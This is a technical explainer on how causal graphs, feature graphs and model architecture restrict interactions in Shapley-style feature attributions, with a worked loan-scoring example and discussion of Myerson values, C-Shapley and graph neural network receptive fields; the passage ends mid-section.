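# Using causal and structural knowledge to restrict interactions in Shapley-style explanations of models

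## What does a cooperative-game explanation compute?

A Shapley-style explanation of a single output of a machine-learning model assigns each input feature a number, called its attribution. The attributions add up to the difference between that output and the model's average output. If a bank's model scores one loan applicant 52 points above the average applicant, the explanation might attribute 29 of those points to income, 16 to savings and 7 to length of employment.

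Shapley-style explanations use arithmetic from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group can share what they produce together. Here the members are the model's features. To find out what a feature contributes, the method compares the model's output with and without it, alongside every possible subset of the other features, of which there are a great many. People who use a model often know something about how its features are related. They may know that two features never interact, that features fall into natural groups, or that one feature causes another. Researchers have developed several methods that start from the same unrestricted calculation and add such knowledge to it as a graph, a hierarchy of groups, a causal order or a full causal graph.

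### Coalition games and the Shapley value

A coalition game consists of a finite set of players, N, and a value function, v, that assigns a number to every subset of N. Each subset, including the empty set and N itself, is a coalition, and the empty coalition has value 0 by convention. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. The problem is to decide how much of the profit each employee should get, given the profit for every possible combination of staff.

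The difficulty is that a player's marginal contribution, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), depends on the coalition S that player i joins. A salesperson adds little on a day when nobody is making anything to sell. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in *A value for n-person games*. Let the players join one at a time, credit each with the change in value at the moment of joining, and average over all n! possible orders:

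φ(i) = (1 / n!) × Σ over all orders of [ v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i) ]

Many orders put the same players ahead of i, so one can group them and write the same quantity as a weighted sum over coalitions:

φ(i) = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the weight by counting orders of arrival. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, then i arrives, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 players can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The weight is therefore the probability that exactly the members of S precede i in a random order.

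Shapley derived his value from three axioms. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, list four, as most modern accounts do:

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to v(N), the value of the full coalition.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
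- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

No other rule satisfies all four in every coalition game.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

A coalition game needs a value for every subset of features, but a trained model needs a complete input and has no output for "income and savings only". Turning the model into a game therefore requires a way to fill in the absent features. The usual method keeps the known features at their actual values, draws the others from a probability distribution, and averages the model's output over the draws. It then subtracts the overall average output so that the empty coalition has value 0. Researchers disagree about which distribution to use.

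Marginal filling-in draws the absent features from their distribution in the population, regardless of the known features' values. To do this, one samples rows from the data, overwrites the known columns with the applicant's values, and runs the model on the result. Conditional filling-in draws the absent features from their distribution among cases that share the known values. If f is the model and x is the case to explain, the marginal average is E[f(x_S, X_rest)] and the conditional average is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

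Marginal and conditional filling-in agree when the features are independent. When they are not, the results can differ a good deal, and *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and both are 1 in half of the cases. For the case (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to share out. Marginal filling-in gives all of it to the first feature. Conditional filling-in gives 1/4 to each, even though the model doesn't use the second input, because knowing the second input reveals the first.

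Janzing and colleagues consider this decisive in favor of the marginal version. They were arguing against *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, the best-known method of this kind. That paper defined the value function by conditional filling-in and offered marginal filling-in only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think marginal filling-in should have been the definition. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional filling-in gave all seven a nonzero attribution. Such attributions could easily mislead an auditor checking whether a model uses a sensitive feature.

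However, marginal filling-in feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as a body weight with an incompatible body mass index, and the model's output on such inputs may mean very little. Chen and colleagues also point out that an auditor sometimes wants correlated features to share credit, since this can expose a model that relies on a protected attribute through a proxy. They recommend marginal filling-in for describing the model's formula and conditional filling-in for describing what information its output depends on.

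The conditional version is much harder to compute. In an example from Chen and colleagues, few people in any data set are exactly 5.879 feet tall, so there is almost no data to average over. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distributions are typically unknown and have to be approximated across the coalitions. Recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP instead default to marginal filling-in, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

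The third option requires a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. No path of arrows leads back to its starting point. For example, season affects temperature, and temperature affects how many people rent bicycles, so the graph runs season → temperature → rentals. Two variables with no arrow between them can still move together if a third affects both. The graph distinguishes observing a value from setting it. A thermometer reading of 30 degrees is evidence that it is summer, but heating the air to 30 degrees does not make it summer. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for setting a variable.

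In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) build causal knowledge into the value function by averaging f over the distribution that would result from setting the known features, E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. Features causally downstream of those set respond to the change, while the rest keep their original distribution. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores season. Marginal filling-in gives season no credit, while conditional and interventional filling-in both give it some. Suppose a second model predicts hotel occupancy from season and ignores temperature. Conditional filling-in still gives temperature some credit, because temperature is evidence about season. Interventional filling-in gives it none, because changing the temperature would not change the season.

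In much of the literature and software, "interventional Shapley values" confusingly means the marginal kind. Janzing and colleagues use "intervention" to mean changing the numbers that enter the program. Overwriting one input leaves the others alone, so on this reading the do-expression reduces to the marginal average. Heskes and colleagues mean interventions on the season and the temperature themselves. This requires the causal graph, which Chen and colleagues object is unknown in the vast majority of applications.

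The uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen the value function v, and no way of summarising the coalition values can correct a bad choice. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that a single model has many Shapley values, one for each way of building the game. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, go further and argue that the axioms other than efficiency lend little support to feature attribution, because they govern only how one summarises the coalition values.

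### Interactions, and a worked example

A coalition may be worth more or less than its members are worth separately. The Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, measures this. The dividend of a single player is that player's value alone. The dividend of a larger coalition is whatever part of its value none of its smaller subsets accounts for:

d(S) = v(S) − Σ of d(T) over all T strictly inside S

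For a pair of features, A and B, the dividend is v(AB) − v(A) − v(B). A positive dividend means the two features contribute more together than they do separately in total, and a negative one usually means they overlap. Below, "interaction" means the dividend of a set of two or more features.

Suppose the loan applicant's three features are A (savings), B (income) and C (length of employment). Their individual dividends are 10, 20 and 4. The interaction dividends are 12 for A with B, 6 for B with C, and 0 for A with C and for all three together. The value of a coalition is the sum of all dividends whose features all belong to it.

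| Coalition | Dividends inside it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 |
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 20 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| A, B | 10 + 20 + 12 | 42 |
| A, C | 10 + 4 | 14 |
| B, C | 20 + 4 + 6 | 30 |
| A, B, C | 10 + 20 + 4 + 12 + 6 | 52 |

The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its coalition. To see why, take a game in which the only nonzero dividend is the 12 that A and B share. Nothing happens until both are present, so whichever of them arrives second collects the whole 12. In a random order each arrives second half of the time, and each gets 6 on average. The same reasoning covers a coalition of k players, each of whom arrives last with probability 1/k. Every coalition game is a sum of such one-dividend games, and linearity allows one to add the shares:

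φ(i) = Σ over all S that contain i of d(S) / |S|

So A receives 10 + 12/2 = 16, B receives 20 + 12/2 + 6/2 = 29, and C receives 4 + 6/2 = 7, for a total of 52. Averaging over all the joining orders gives the same answer.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 38 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 22 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 22 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 38 | 4 |
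| C, B, A | 22 | 26 | 4 |
| Average | 16 | 29 | 7 |

Income adds between 20 points, when it comes first, and 38, when it comes last. The two interactions cause all of this variation. In a game without interactions, order would not matter and each feature would get its own dividend.

Interactions are a property of the value function, not of the model's formula. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, the model returns only its first input. Yet under conditional filling-in, each feature alone is worth 1/2 and the pair is also worth 1/2, so the interaction is −1/2. Someone who reads the code and reports that two features never interact may be right about the marginal game but wrong about the conditional one.

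### The cost of evaluating every coalition

The dividend formula required little calculation in the example because the dividends were given. For a real model, one has to work them out from the coalition values, and n features have 2ⁿ coalitions. Three features have 8, 15 have 32,768, and 20 have more than a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Each coalition value is also usually an average. If one fills in the absent features from 100 rows of data, explaining a single prediction of a 15-feature model takes nearly 3.3 million runs of the model.

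The problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an algorithm that avoids this kind of growth for every game. Most software therefore estimates the Shapley values. One method is to sample joining orders at random and average the contributions, though halving the typical error takes about four times as many orders. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, instead fits a weighted linear regression to a sample of coalitions. Neither method requires information about how the features relate to one another.

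### Skipping evaluations and changing the game

Structural knowledge can also reduce the number of model evaluations. Suppose we know that A and C do not interact and that there is no three-way interaction. Then v(AC) must be 10 + 4 = 14 and v(ABC) must be 42 + 30 − 20 = 52, so neither has to be evaluated. That saves only two evaluations out of eight, but the saving grows quickly with the number of features. If a model with 15 features has no interactions beyond pairs, the values for the empty coalition, the 15 single features and the 105 pairs determine all the others, so the model needs 121 evaluations instead of 32,768. The attributions do not change. TreeSHAP also uses structure, in its case the branches of a decision-tree model, to compute exact Shapley values in polynomial time.

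Other uses of structure deliberately change the scores. Using a causal graph to fill in missing features by intervention, rather than from their marginal distribution, changes the coalitions' values. The Owen value divides the output among groups of features first and then within each group. The asymmetric Shapley value, from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), uses only the feature orderings that respect a given causal order. In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn about a related case, in which an analyst merges features into blocks and treats each block as one player. Changing the blocks changes the game, so scores from different sets of blocks are not directly comparable.

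Methods that use structural knowledge only to skip evaluations need a different justification from methods that use it to change the game. The first kind can be checked on a small model by comparing its results with the unrestricted Shapley value. The second kind has no such benchmark, so its defenders have to argue that it answers a better question. The same knowledge can have either effect, depending on the model. For example, the Myerson value treats the worth of a coalition that the supplied graph disconnects as the sum of the worths of its connected parts. If features in separate parts do not interact, this gives the ordinary Shapley value with fewer evaluations. If they do interact, it gives the solution of a different game.

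## How does a graph of features restrict the interactions?

The simplest structure an analyst can supply is an undirected graph, with a node for each feature and an edge between any two features that may interact directly. In *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977), the economist Roger Myerson analyzed coalition games in which a graph restricts who can cooperate. The players are people, who can cooperate only if they can communicate directly or through other members of the same coalition. Researchers have since applied his construction to model explanations by replacing the people with features.

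### Myerson's restricted game

A coalition is connected if one can get from any member to any other along edges without leaving the coalition. A coalition that is not connected falls apart into two or more connected parts. Myerson let connected coalitions keep their value and made every other coalition worth the sum of its parts:

v_G(S) = Σ of v(K) over all connected parts K of S

The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this restricted game v_G.

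If the graph for the loan applicant's savings (A), income (B) and length of employment (C) is the path A–B–C, the only disconnected coalition is AC. The restricted game gives AC a value of 10 + 4 = 14, which it already had because savings and length of employment do not interact. The game is therefore unchanged, and the Myerson value is the same as the Shapley value, with 16 for A, 29 for B and 7 for C.

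Myerson proved that only one rule satisfies two axioms:

- Component efficiency: in each connected part of the whole graph, the players' shares add up to the value of that part.
- Fairness: adding or deleting an edge changes the shares of the two players it joins by the same amount.

These axioms are enough to calculate the shares without averaging over joining orders. With no edges, A, B and C get their own values of 10, 20 and 4. With only the edge A–B, the pair is worth 42, which is 12 more than A and B are worth separately. By fairness, each gets 6 of that 12, so the shares are 16, 26 and 4. With only the edge B–C, they are 10, 23 and 7. With both edges, the shares a, b and c must satisfy a − 10 = b − 23 by fairness for A–B, b − 26 = c − 4 by fairness for B–C, and a + b + c = 52 by component efficiency. The only solution is 16, 29 and 7.

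The same argument works for any graph, one edge at a time. Within each connected part, the fairness equations determine the differences between the players' shares, and component efficiency determines the total. The review *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) also describes a stability property. If merging separate coalitions never lowers their total value, adding an edge never lowers the share of either player it joins. Games built from models often don't meet this condition, because features that carry overlapping information have negative interactions.

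Component efficiency is weaker than the efficiency axiom of the Shapley value. If the analyst draws only the edge A–B, the three attributions add up to 46, although the applicant's score is 52 points above average. The 6 points from the interaction of income with length of employment are not assigned to any feature. The *Documentation* of the Myerson package, a Python library for these calculations, warns that the value of the full coalition may differ from the model's prediction when the graph is disconnected.

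### Counting the connected coalitions

The restricted game depends only on the values of connected coalitions, so the model never has to run on any others. How many model runs this avoids depends on the shape of the graph.

| Graph on 15 features | Edges | Connected coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate groups of five, every pair in a group joined | 30 | 93 |
| Path | 14 | 120 |
| Ring | 15 | 211 |
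| Star | 14 | 16,398 |
| Complete graph | 105 | 32,767 |

With 15 features arranged in a path, a connected coalition is a set of consecutive features, and there are 15 × 16 / 2 = 120 of them. In a star, the hub forms a connected coalition with any of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets of the other features, and each of those 14 features is also connected on its own. The star therefore has over a hundred times as many connected coalitions as the path, although both have the same number of edges. In a complete graph, every coalition is connected, which gives the ordinary Shapley value. If each coalition is evaluated on 100 rows of data, the path requires 12,000 runs of the model, compared with almost 3.3 million without a graph.

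Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez (2022), in *Towards a more efficient computation of individual attribute and policy contribution*, obtain the saving with a cache, a table of values already computed. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Go through the coalitions from smallest to largest.
2. Split each one into its connected parts.
3. Look up each part in the cache, and evaluate it only if it is missing.
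4. Add up the values of the parts and store the sum as the coalition's value.
5. Put the stored values into the usual Shapley formula.

This still lists all 2ⁿ coalitions. For 15 features that hardly matters, since an addition takes far less computation than a run of the model, but for 40 features just listing them would be impractical.

In *Algorithms for the Shapley and Myerson Values in Graph-restricted Games*, Skibski, Michalak and colleagues (2014) presented the first algorithm for the Myerson value on arbitrary graphs, which also removed the listing. It grows a connected coalition from a single player. At each neighbor, it splits the search into two branches, one that adds the neighbor and one that permanently excludes it, so it reaches every connected coalition exactly once.

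To turn these coalitions into shares, they asked when the value of a connected coalition S affects player i's share. Let s be the number of players in S and m the number of players outside S who have an edge to a player in S.

- If i belongs to S, then v(S) counts in i's favor when i is the last member of S to join and none of the neighbors has joined yet. In a random order this has probability (s − 1)! m! / (s + m)!.
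- If i is a neighbor of S, then v(S) counts against i when all of S has joined and i is the first neighbor to follow. This has probability s! (m − 1)! / (s + m)!.

For savings on the path A–B–C, the coalitions A, AB and ABC add 10/2 + 42/6 + 52/3, and B and BC subtract 20/6 + 30/3, which gives 16 again.

The running time is at most proportional to the number of connected coalitions times the number of edges. On graphs such as paths, where the number of connected coalitions is polynomial in the number of players, the whole calculation takes polynomial time. This is not true of stars, where the number of connected coalitions grows exponentially. Skibski and colleagues' method took 67 seconds on average just to list the connected coalitions of random networks with 30 nodes, compared with 161 seconds for the best earlier method.

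### When the restriction changes nothing

If every coalition with a nonzero dividend is connected, as in the loan example, the restricted game is identical to the original one, so the Myerson value equals the Shapley value.

The proof takes a few lines. The value of a coalition S is the sum of the dividends of all the coalitions inside it. Let T be one of these with a nonzero dividend. By assumption T is connected, so it must lie entirely within one connected part of S; if it had members in two parts, the edges inside T would join those parts. We can therefore sort the dividends by the part they lie in:

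v(S) = Σ over parts K of [ Σ of d(T) over all T inside K ] = Σ over parts K of v(K) = v_G(S)

The converse also holds. Suppose some disconnected coalitions have nonzero dividends, and let T be a smallest one. Any smaller coalition within T that has members in more than one connected part of T is disconnected, so its dividend is zero. The value of T then differs from the sum of its parts' values by d(T), so the restricted game gives T the wrong value. Game theorists call games that pass this test on a given graph Γ "Γ-component additive", a term Potters and Reijnierse use in the title of their paper, *Γ-component Additive Games*.

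A three-way interaction needs only two edges to meet the condition, since the path A–B–C already connects the coalition ABC. The path would still give exact Shapley values if the loan model had an interaction among all three features. Extra edges do not affect exactness, because they only make more coalitions connected. An analyst who is unsure whether two features interact can therefore draw the edge, which requires more evaluations.

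The rule depends on Myerson's decision to add up the values of a disconnected coalition's parts. Skibski and colleagues also discuss a more recent convention, under which a disconnected coalition is worth nothing. In the loan example, this would cut the value of AC from 14 to 0 and change the attributions to about 13.7, 33.7 and 4.7, even though A and C do not interact. Income would gain only because it is in the middle of the graph. Skibski and colleagues compared the two conventions on a network of 36 people linked to the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which each person had a weight representing additional intelligence about them. Under the zero convention, the ranking depended almost entirely on the graph. Randomly reshuffling the weights changed the six top-ranked people in only 3% of trials, compared with more than 80% under Myerson's convention.

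### Where the dividend of a disconnected coalition goes

When the condition fails, the restricted game moves the dividends of disconnected coalitions to connected ones. In *The average tree solution for cycle-free graph games*, Herings, van der Laan and Talman (2008) restate Guillermo Owen's 1986 theorem that, on a graph without cycles, the dividend of a disconnected coalition goes to the smallest connected coalition that contains it. This larger coalition consists of the original members and everyone on the paths between them. The Myerson value then splits the dividend equally among all of these players.

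If savings and length of employment do interact, with a dividend of 6, the applicant scores 58 points above average. The Shapley value gives each of these two features 3 of the 6 points, for totals of 19, 29 and 10. On the path A–B–C, AC is disconnected, so its 6 points go to ABC and are split equally among the three features. Income therefore gets 2 points from an interaction it takes no part in, and the Myerson value is 18, 31 and 9.

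The Myerson value spreads an interaction over more features when the interacting features are farther apart in the graph. If the two ends of a five-feature path have an interaction of 10, the Shapley value gives 5 to each end, while the Myerson value gives 2 to each of the five features. The three middle features receive this credit even if the model ignores them, which would make them null players in the original game. An auditor who saw their attributions would reasonably conclude that the model uses them. For games whose value comes from pairs of players, *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) states the same arithmetic as a path-sharing rule, which makes the Myerson value on a tree quick to compute by hand.

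If two interacting features lie in disconnected parts of the graph, no connected coalition contains both, and their dividend disappears from the attributions. Cycles are more complicated because they can connect two features by more than one route. Suppose four features form a ring, 1–2–3–4–1, and features 1 and 3 have an interaction of 12. Either 2 or 4 can connect them, and the Myerson value gives 5 each to features 1 and 3 and 1 each to features 2 and 4. If 2 and 4 also have an interaction of 12, each feature gets 6, which is also its Shapley value (12/2). The attributions can therefore match the Shapley values by coincidence even though the restriction has changed the game.

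### A graph of the data is not a graph of the interactions

The condition concerns dividends, which depend on the model, the data and the way of filling in absent features. An analyst may already have a graph showing which features are statistically dependent, but that graph does not by itself show whether the condition holds.

Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The data graph has no edge between them. For the case (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average is 0.25. If only one feature is known, the expected output is 0.5, so each feature alone adds 0.25 to the average. Together they add 0.75, so their interaction is 0.25. Marginal and conditional filling-in give the same values because the features are independent. Without an edge, the interaction is excluded, so each feature gets 0.25 and a third of the 0.75 is left unexplained.

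In another example, a model adds two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, that take the same value 90% of the time, so the data graph has an edge between them. For the input (1, 1), the output is 2 and the average output is 1, so the pair is worth 1. Under marginal filling-in, knowing that one feature is 1 raises the expected output to 1.5. Each feature alone is worth 0.5, and there is no interaction. Under conditional filling-in, knowing that one feature is 1 also raises the expected value of the other to 0.9, so the expected output is 1.9. Each feature alone is then worth 0.9, and the interaction is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.

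| | Product, independent features | Sum, correlated features, marginal | Sum, correlated features, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each feature alone | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Value of both | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0.25 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Edge in the data graph | no | yes | yes |
| Edge needed for exactness | yes | no | yes |

With three features, the data graph can fail even for additive models under conditional filling-in, although the last column might suggest otherwise. Let B be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let A and C be two noisy readings of B, each correct 90% of the time, with independent errors. Once B is known, A gives no further information about C, so a graph of direct dependence is the path A–B–C. The model returns B, and all three features equal 1. Under conditional filling-in, A and C are worth 0.4 each but only about 0.49 together, since the second reading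 adds little to the first. The restricted game adds their separate values, making the pair worth 0.8, although all three features together are worth only 0.5. The Shapley value gives about 0.15 to A, 0.20 to B and 0.15 to C. The Myerson value gives them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, so the only feature the model uses receives the least credit.

Under marginal filling-in, the model's formula alone can provide a suitable graph. If the formula is a sum of terms, each involving only some of the features, then a group of features can have a joint dividend only if one term contains them all. It is therefore enough for the graph to join every two features that share a term. In a decision tree, each leaf supplies a term that contains the features tested on the path to it. Many neural networks have no useful decomposition of this kind, so the safe graph for them may be the complete one.

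Filling in missing features from their conditional distribution requires more edges. A safe procedure is to draw an edge between any two features that are dependent in the data or share a term in the model, and then connect every pair of features within each connected part of the graph. The model is then a sum of functions, one for each part, and the parts are independent of one another, so no dividend can involve features from different parts. This helps a lot if 15 features fall into three groups of five, but not at all if all the features depend on one another, as is common in social and medical data.

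An analyst can also test a proposed graph by evaluating the model on a random sample of disconnected coalitions and comparing each coalition's value with the sum of the values of its connected parts. If the graph is correct, the two should be equal, apart from sampling error. A small sample can miss a rare interaction, but it will usually reveal a graph that is badly wrong.

### A shortcut or a different division

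Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez use the Myerson value for one of its two purposes, which is to approximate Shapley values with less computation. They assume that, in the system they study, v for any coalition equals the sum of v over the coalition's connected parts. This assumption is false if features interact without a connection in the graph. They expect a good approximation when the neglected interactions are weak, which is reasonable because the error is proportional to the missing dividends. On the path A–B–C, an overlooked interaction of size δ between the ends shifts their attributions by δ/6 each and the middle one by δ/3. In a simulated combat game, they found no statistically significant difference between the Myerson and Shapley values.

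Myerson's sum, by contrast, defines a new game, so it may be inappropriate but cannot be false. It can be quite natural in politics, where parties that refuse to deal with each other cannot govern together, so the graph describes what coalitions can achieve. *Downsian Competition for the Myerson Value* (2026) models parties that form governments, where a coalition's value is its probability of succeeding. In one example, four parties form two linked pairs, with no link between the pairs, and each pair is worth 1/2. A party contributes only if its partner has already joined, which happens in half of the joining orders, so each party gets 1/4.

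A model can use savings and length of employment together whether or not the analyst has drawn an edge between them. Anyone who prefers the Myerson value as a way of dividing credit in its own right has to explain why the model's actual behavior on those two features together should not count.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, offer such an explanation for models whose input is a graph. One of their examples is a sentence that describes a film as "good-natured" and "not a bad way to spend an hour", with edges from a grammatical parser. The Shapley value includes the coalition of "not" and "good", which makes "good" look less positive, although "not" applies to "bad" in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues argue that "not" should interact with other words only when "bad" is present to connect them, and they adopt a relative of the Myerson value, developed by Gérard Hamiache and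 Florian Navarro, that works this way. Their argument is reasonable when disconnected coalitions are fragments that the model was never meant to read. It is much weaker for a table of loan applicants, where savings and length of employment are a sensible partial description of an applicant.

The fairness axiom is also harder to justify for features. When two people open a line of communication, both make it possible, so it seems fair that they gain equally. An edge between two features is a claim made by the analyst, and it isn't obvious why adding or removing it should change the two features' attributions by the same amount.

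Dividing a payoff fairly on a graph also requires choosing among several rules. Herings and colleagues compare three that start from the same restricted game but split its dividends differently. The Myerson value splits each dividend equally. The position value gives larger shares to members with more edges inside the coalition. Their own average tree solution gives larger shares to members who connect the coalition to many players outside it. In the original loan example, the position value matches the Shapley value, but the average tree solution gives 14, 32 and 6, even though the graph covers every interaction. Hellman and Peretz, in *Values for Cooperative Games over Graphs and Games with Inadmissible Coalitions*, define another value for games in which only connected coalitions can form.

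Herings and colleagues defend the average tree solution because it is stable. In one of their examples, on a path of three players, players 1 and 2 together produce 1, players 2 and 3 produce 2, all three also produce 2, and every other coalition produces nothing. The Myerson value gives player 1 a share of 1/6, so players 2 and 3 would get more by leaving and keeping the whole 2. The average tree solution gives player 1 nothing. Stability matters for people who can leave an agreement, but features can't leave, so it is little reason to prefer one attribution over another.

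The case for using the Myerson value as a shortcut is much stronger for explaining a model's output on ordinary tabular data, where an exact condition and a benchmark support it. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* describes a measure that could help here, the Myerson value minus the Shapley value, which Daniel Gómez and colleagues proposed in 2003 for ranking people in networks. They interpreted the difference as the power a player gains from its position. For a feature, the difference is the credit that comes from the analyst's graph and not from the model, and one can compute it on a small example to check whether it is close to zero.

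### Sampling on larger graphs

Dense graphs, and even stars, soon have too many connected coalitions for an exact calculation. Tarkowski, Matejczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value*, compared three ways to estimate the Myerson value by random sampling:

- Sampling joining orders works as it does for the Shapley value, except that one splits each coalition into its connected parts before evaluating it.
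- A hybrid method computes the contributions to the smallest and largest coalitions exactly and samples only those in between.
- Sampling connected coalitions means drawing coalitions at random, discarding the disconnected ones, and applying the formula of Skibski and colleagues to the rest.

They tested the methods on 15-player games, where they could compute the exact answer, using several kinds of value functions and graphs. The hybrid method was the most accurate. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, but there are very few coalitions of the smallest and largest sizes. With 15 players, a given player can join 16,384 coalitions. Only 30 of them have 0, 1, 13 or 14 members, yet those 30 carry 4/15 of the weight. Computing them exactly takes almost no computation and leaves less than three quarters of the weight to be estimated by sampling.

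Sampling connected coalitions did worst, even when all the methods had the same running time. On a ring of 15 players, only about one coalition in 155 is connected, so the method discards nearly all its draws. Tarkowski and colleagues leave open whether drawing connected coalitions directly would do better. A comparison at 15 players also cannot show which method is best for hundreds of players.

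A graph can also make sampling harder. Tarkowski and colleagues give the example of a five-player star in which a coalition of k players is worth k². In the unrestricted game, a player adds between 1 and 9. In the restricted game, four players without the hub are worth only 4, and the hub adds 21 when it joins them. The range of possible contributions grows from 8 to 20. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard guarantee for sampling, requires a number of samples proportional to the square of this range, or about six times as many here. This problem does not arise if the graph covers all the interactions, because the two games are then the same.

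The Myerson package offers an exact calculator for small graphs and a sampler for larger ones. A cache is still useful with sampling because the same connected parts recur across coalitions. A path of 100 features has only 5,050 connected parts, few enough to make sampling unnecessary. On a star of 100 features, a random coalition without the hub splits into single features whose values are already in the cache, so about half of all coalitions need no new evaluation. Almost every coalition that includes the hub is new and must be evaluated.

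## What if the graph comes with the model's input or architecture?

Many inputs already have a graph. Bonds join the atoms of a molecule, friendships join the members of a social network, and nerve fibers join the regions of a brain. Words in a sentence form a chain, and pixels in an image form a grid. To explain a model that takes such an input, one usually treats the nodes as players and asks how much each one contributed to the output.

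A graph that comes with the input, such as the bonds in a molecule, describes the input and may not match the interactions in the model. The model may treat two bonded atoms separately or combine two atoms that have no bond between them. This matters when the graph is used in Myerson's restricted game, because the Myerson value equals the Shapley value only if the model has no interactions among disconnected nodes. The architecture can sometimes show whether this condition holds, because it limits which nodes the model can combine.

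### Neighborhoods in text and images

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, used the chain of words in a text and the grid of pixels in an image to reduce the number of model evaluations. In one of their examples, a classifier rates a film review as negative: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" has little sentiment of its own, so its contribution shows only in combination with "heartwarming" and "entertaining", and words farther away should affect it less.

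L-Shapley (L for "local") scores each feature by its ordinary Shapley value within its neighborhood, meaning all features at most k steps away. In text, this takes about 4ᵏ runs of the model per word. C-Shapley (C for "connected") uses the same neighborhood but keeps only the connected subsets, which in text are sequences of consecutive words. It leaves out fragments such as "It not heartwarming", which rarely occur in real text. The number of model runs per word grows only as k².

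C-Shapley comes from the Myerson value. When a feature joins a coalition in Myerson's game, only the connected part that it joins or creates changes in value, so one can ignore the rest. The published formula gives a connected subset of u features the weight 2 / [u(u + 1)(u + 2)]. This weight matches the exact one in Skibski and colleagues' formula only if exactly two features are adjacent to the subset, as with a run of words in the middle of a text. A run that reaches the first or last word has at most one adjacent word, and a single pixel in the middle of an image has four adjacent pixels. On the loan applicant's path A–B–C, the published weights would give income about 12.8 points instead of 29.

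Both methods have error bounds that depend on an assumption about the data. For L-Shapley, the assumption is that a feature carries almost no information about the features outside its neighborhood, given any subset of its neighbors, with or without the model's output. If this remaining information is at most ε, the expected error of L-Shapley is at most 4ε. C-Shapley needs a similar condition for features that are not adjacent to a connected subset, and its bound is 6ε.

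This condition, which Chen and colleagues describe as a Markovian structure, is stronger than the usual Markov property, under which a feature is independent of distant ones once its neighbors are known. Their condition also applies when none of the neighbors is known, so distant features must be nearly independent even then. Film reviews probably don't meet it, since someone who dislikes the opening scene is likely to dislike the ending too.

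Their experiments allowed every method four model runs per feature. They hid the top-ranked words in 1,000 test texts and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell. L-Shapley did best on film reviews, both methods beat the others on news articles, and C-Shapley won by a large margin on a question-and-answer site. C-Shapley, in a version that fits a regression to short phrases or small square patches, also did best on images of handwritten digits and on photographs of deer and horses. L-Shapley would have needed nearly 16,000 runs per image, so they left it out. (Other methods reduce the number of players by grouping pixels into regions.)

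These results suggest that when runs are scarce, evaluating short phrases works better than evaluating random subsets of words. They do not test the error bounds, because hiding words does not measure how close the scores are to the Shapley values. The experiments also replaced absent words with padding. With a fixed filler like this, C-Shapley's accuracy depends on whether the model adds up the effects of separate phrases, which independence in the data does not guarantee.

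### Receptive fields

A message-passing graph neural network computes a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each node. Each layer updates every node's embedding using the node's previous embedding and those of its neighbors. After ℓ layers, a node's embedding depends only on nodes at most ℓ steps away, which make up its receptive field. The final part of the network, called the readout, pools the embeddings, for example by adding them up, and uses an output layer to turn the result into a prediction.

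Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, worked out which interactions such a network can have. They represent an absent node by giving it the average features of all the nodes in the graph, while leaving its edges in place. The argument has three steps:

1. Treat each number in a node's embedding as the value function of a separate game. Masking a node outside the receptive field never changes that number, so the outside node is a null player in this game.
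2. Every dividend that involves a null player is zero. The embedding's game therefore has nonzero dividends only for sets inside the receptive field.
3. If the readout is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of embeddings plus a constant. The dividends of a sum of games are the sums of their dividends, so a set of nodes can interact only if a single receptive field contains all of them.

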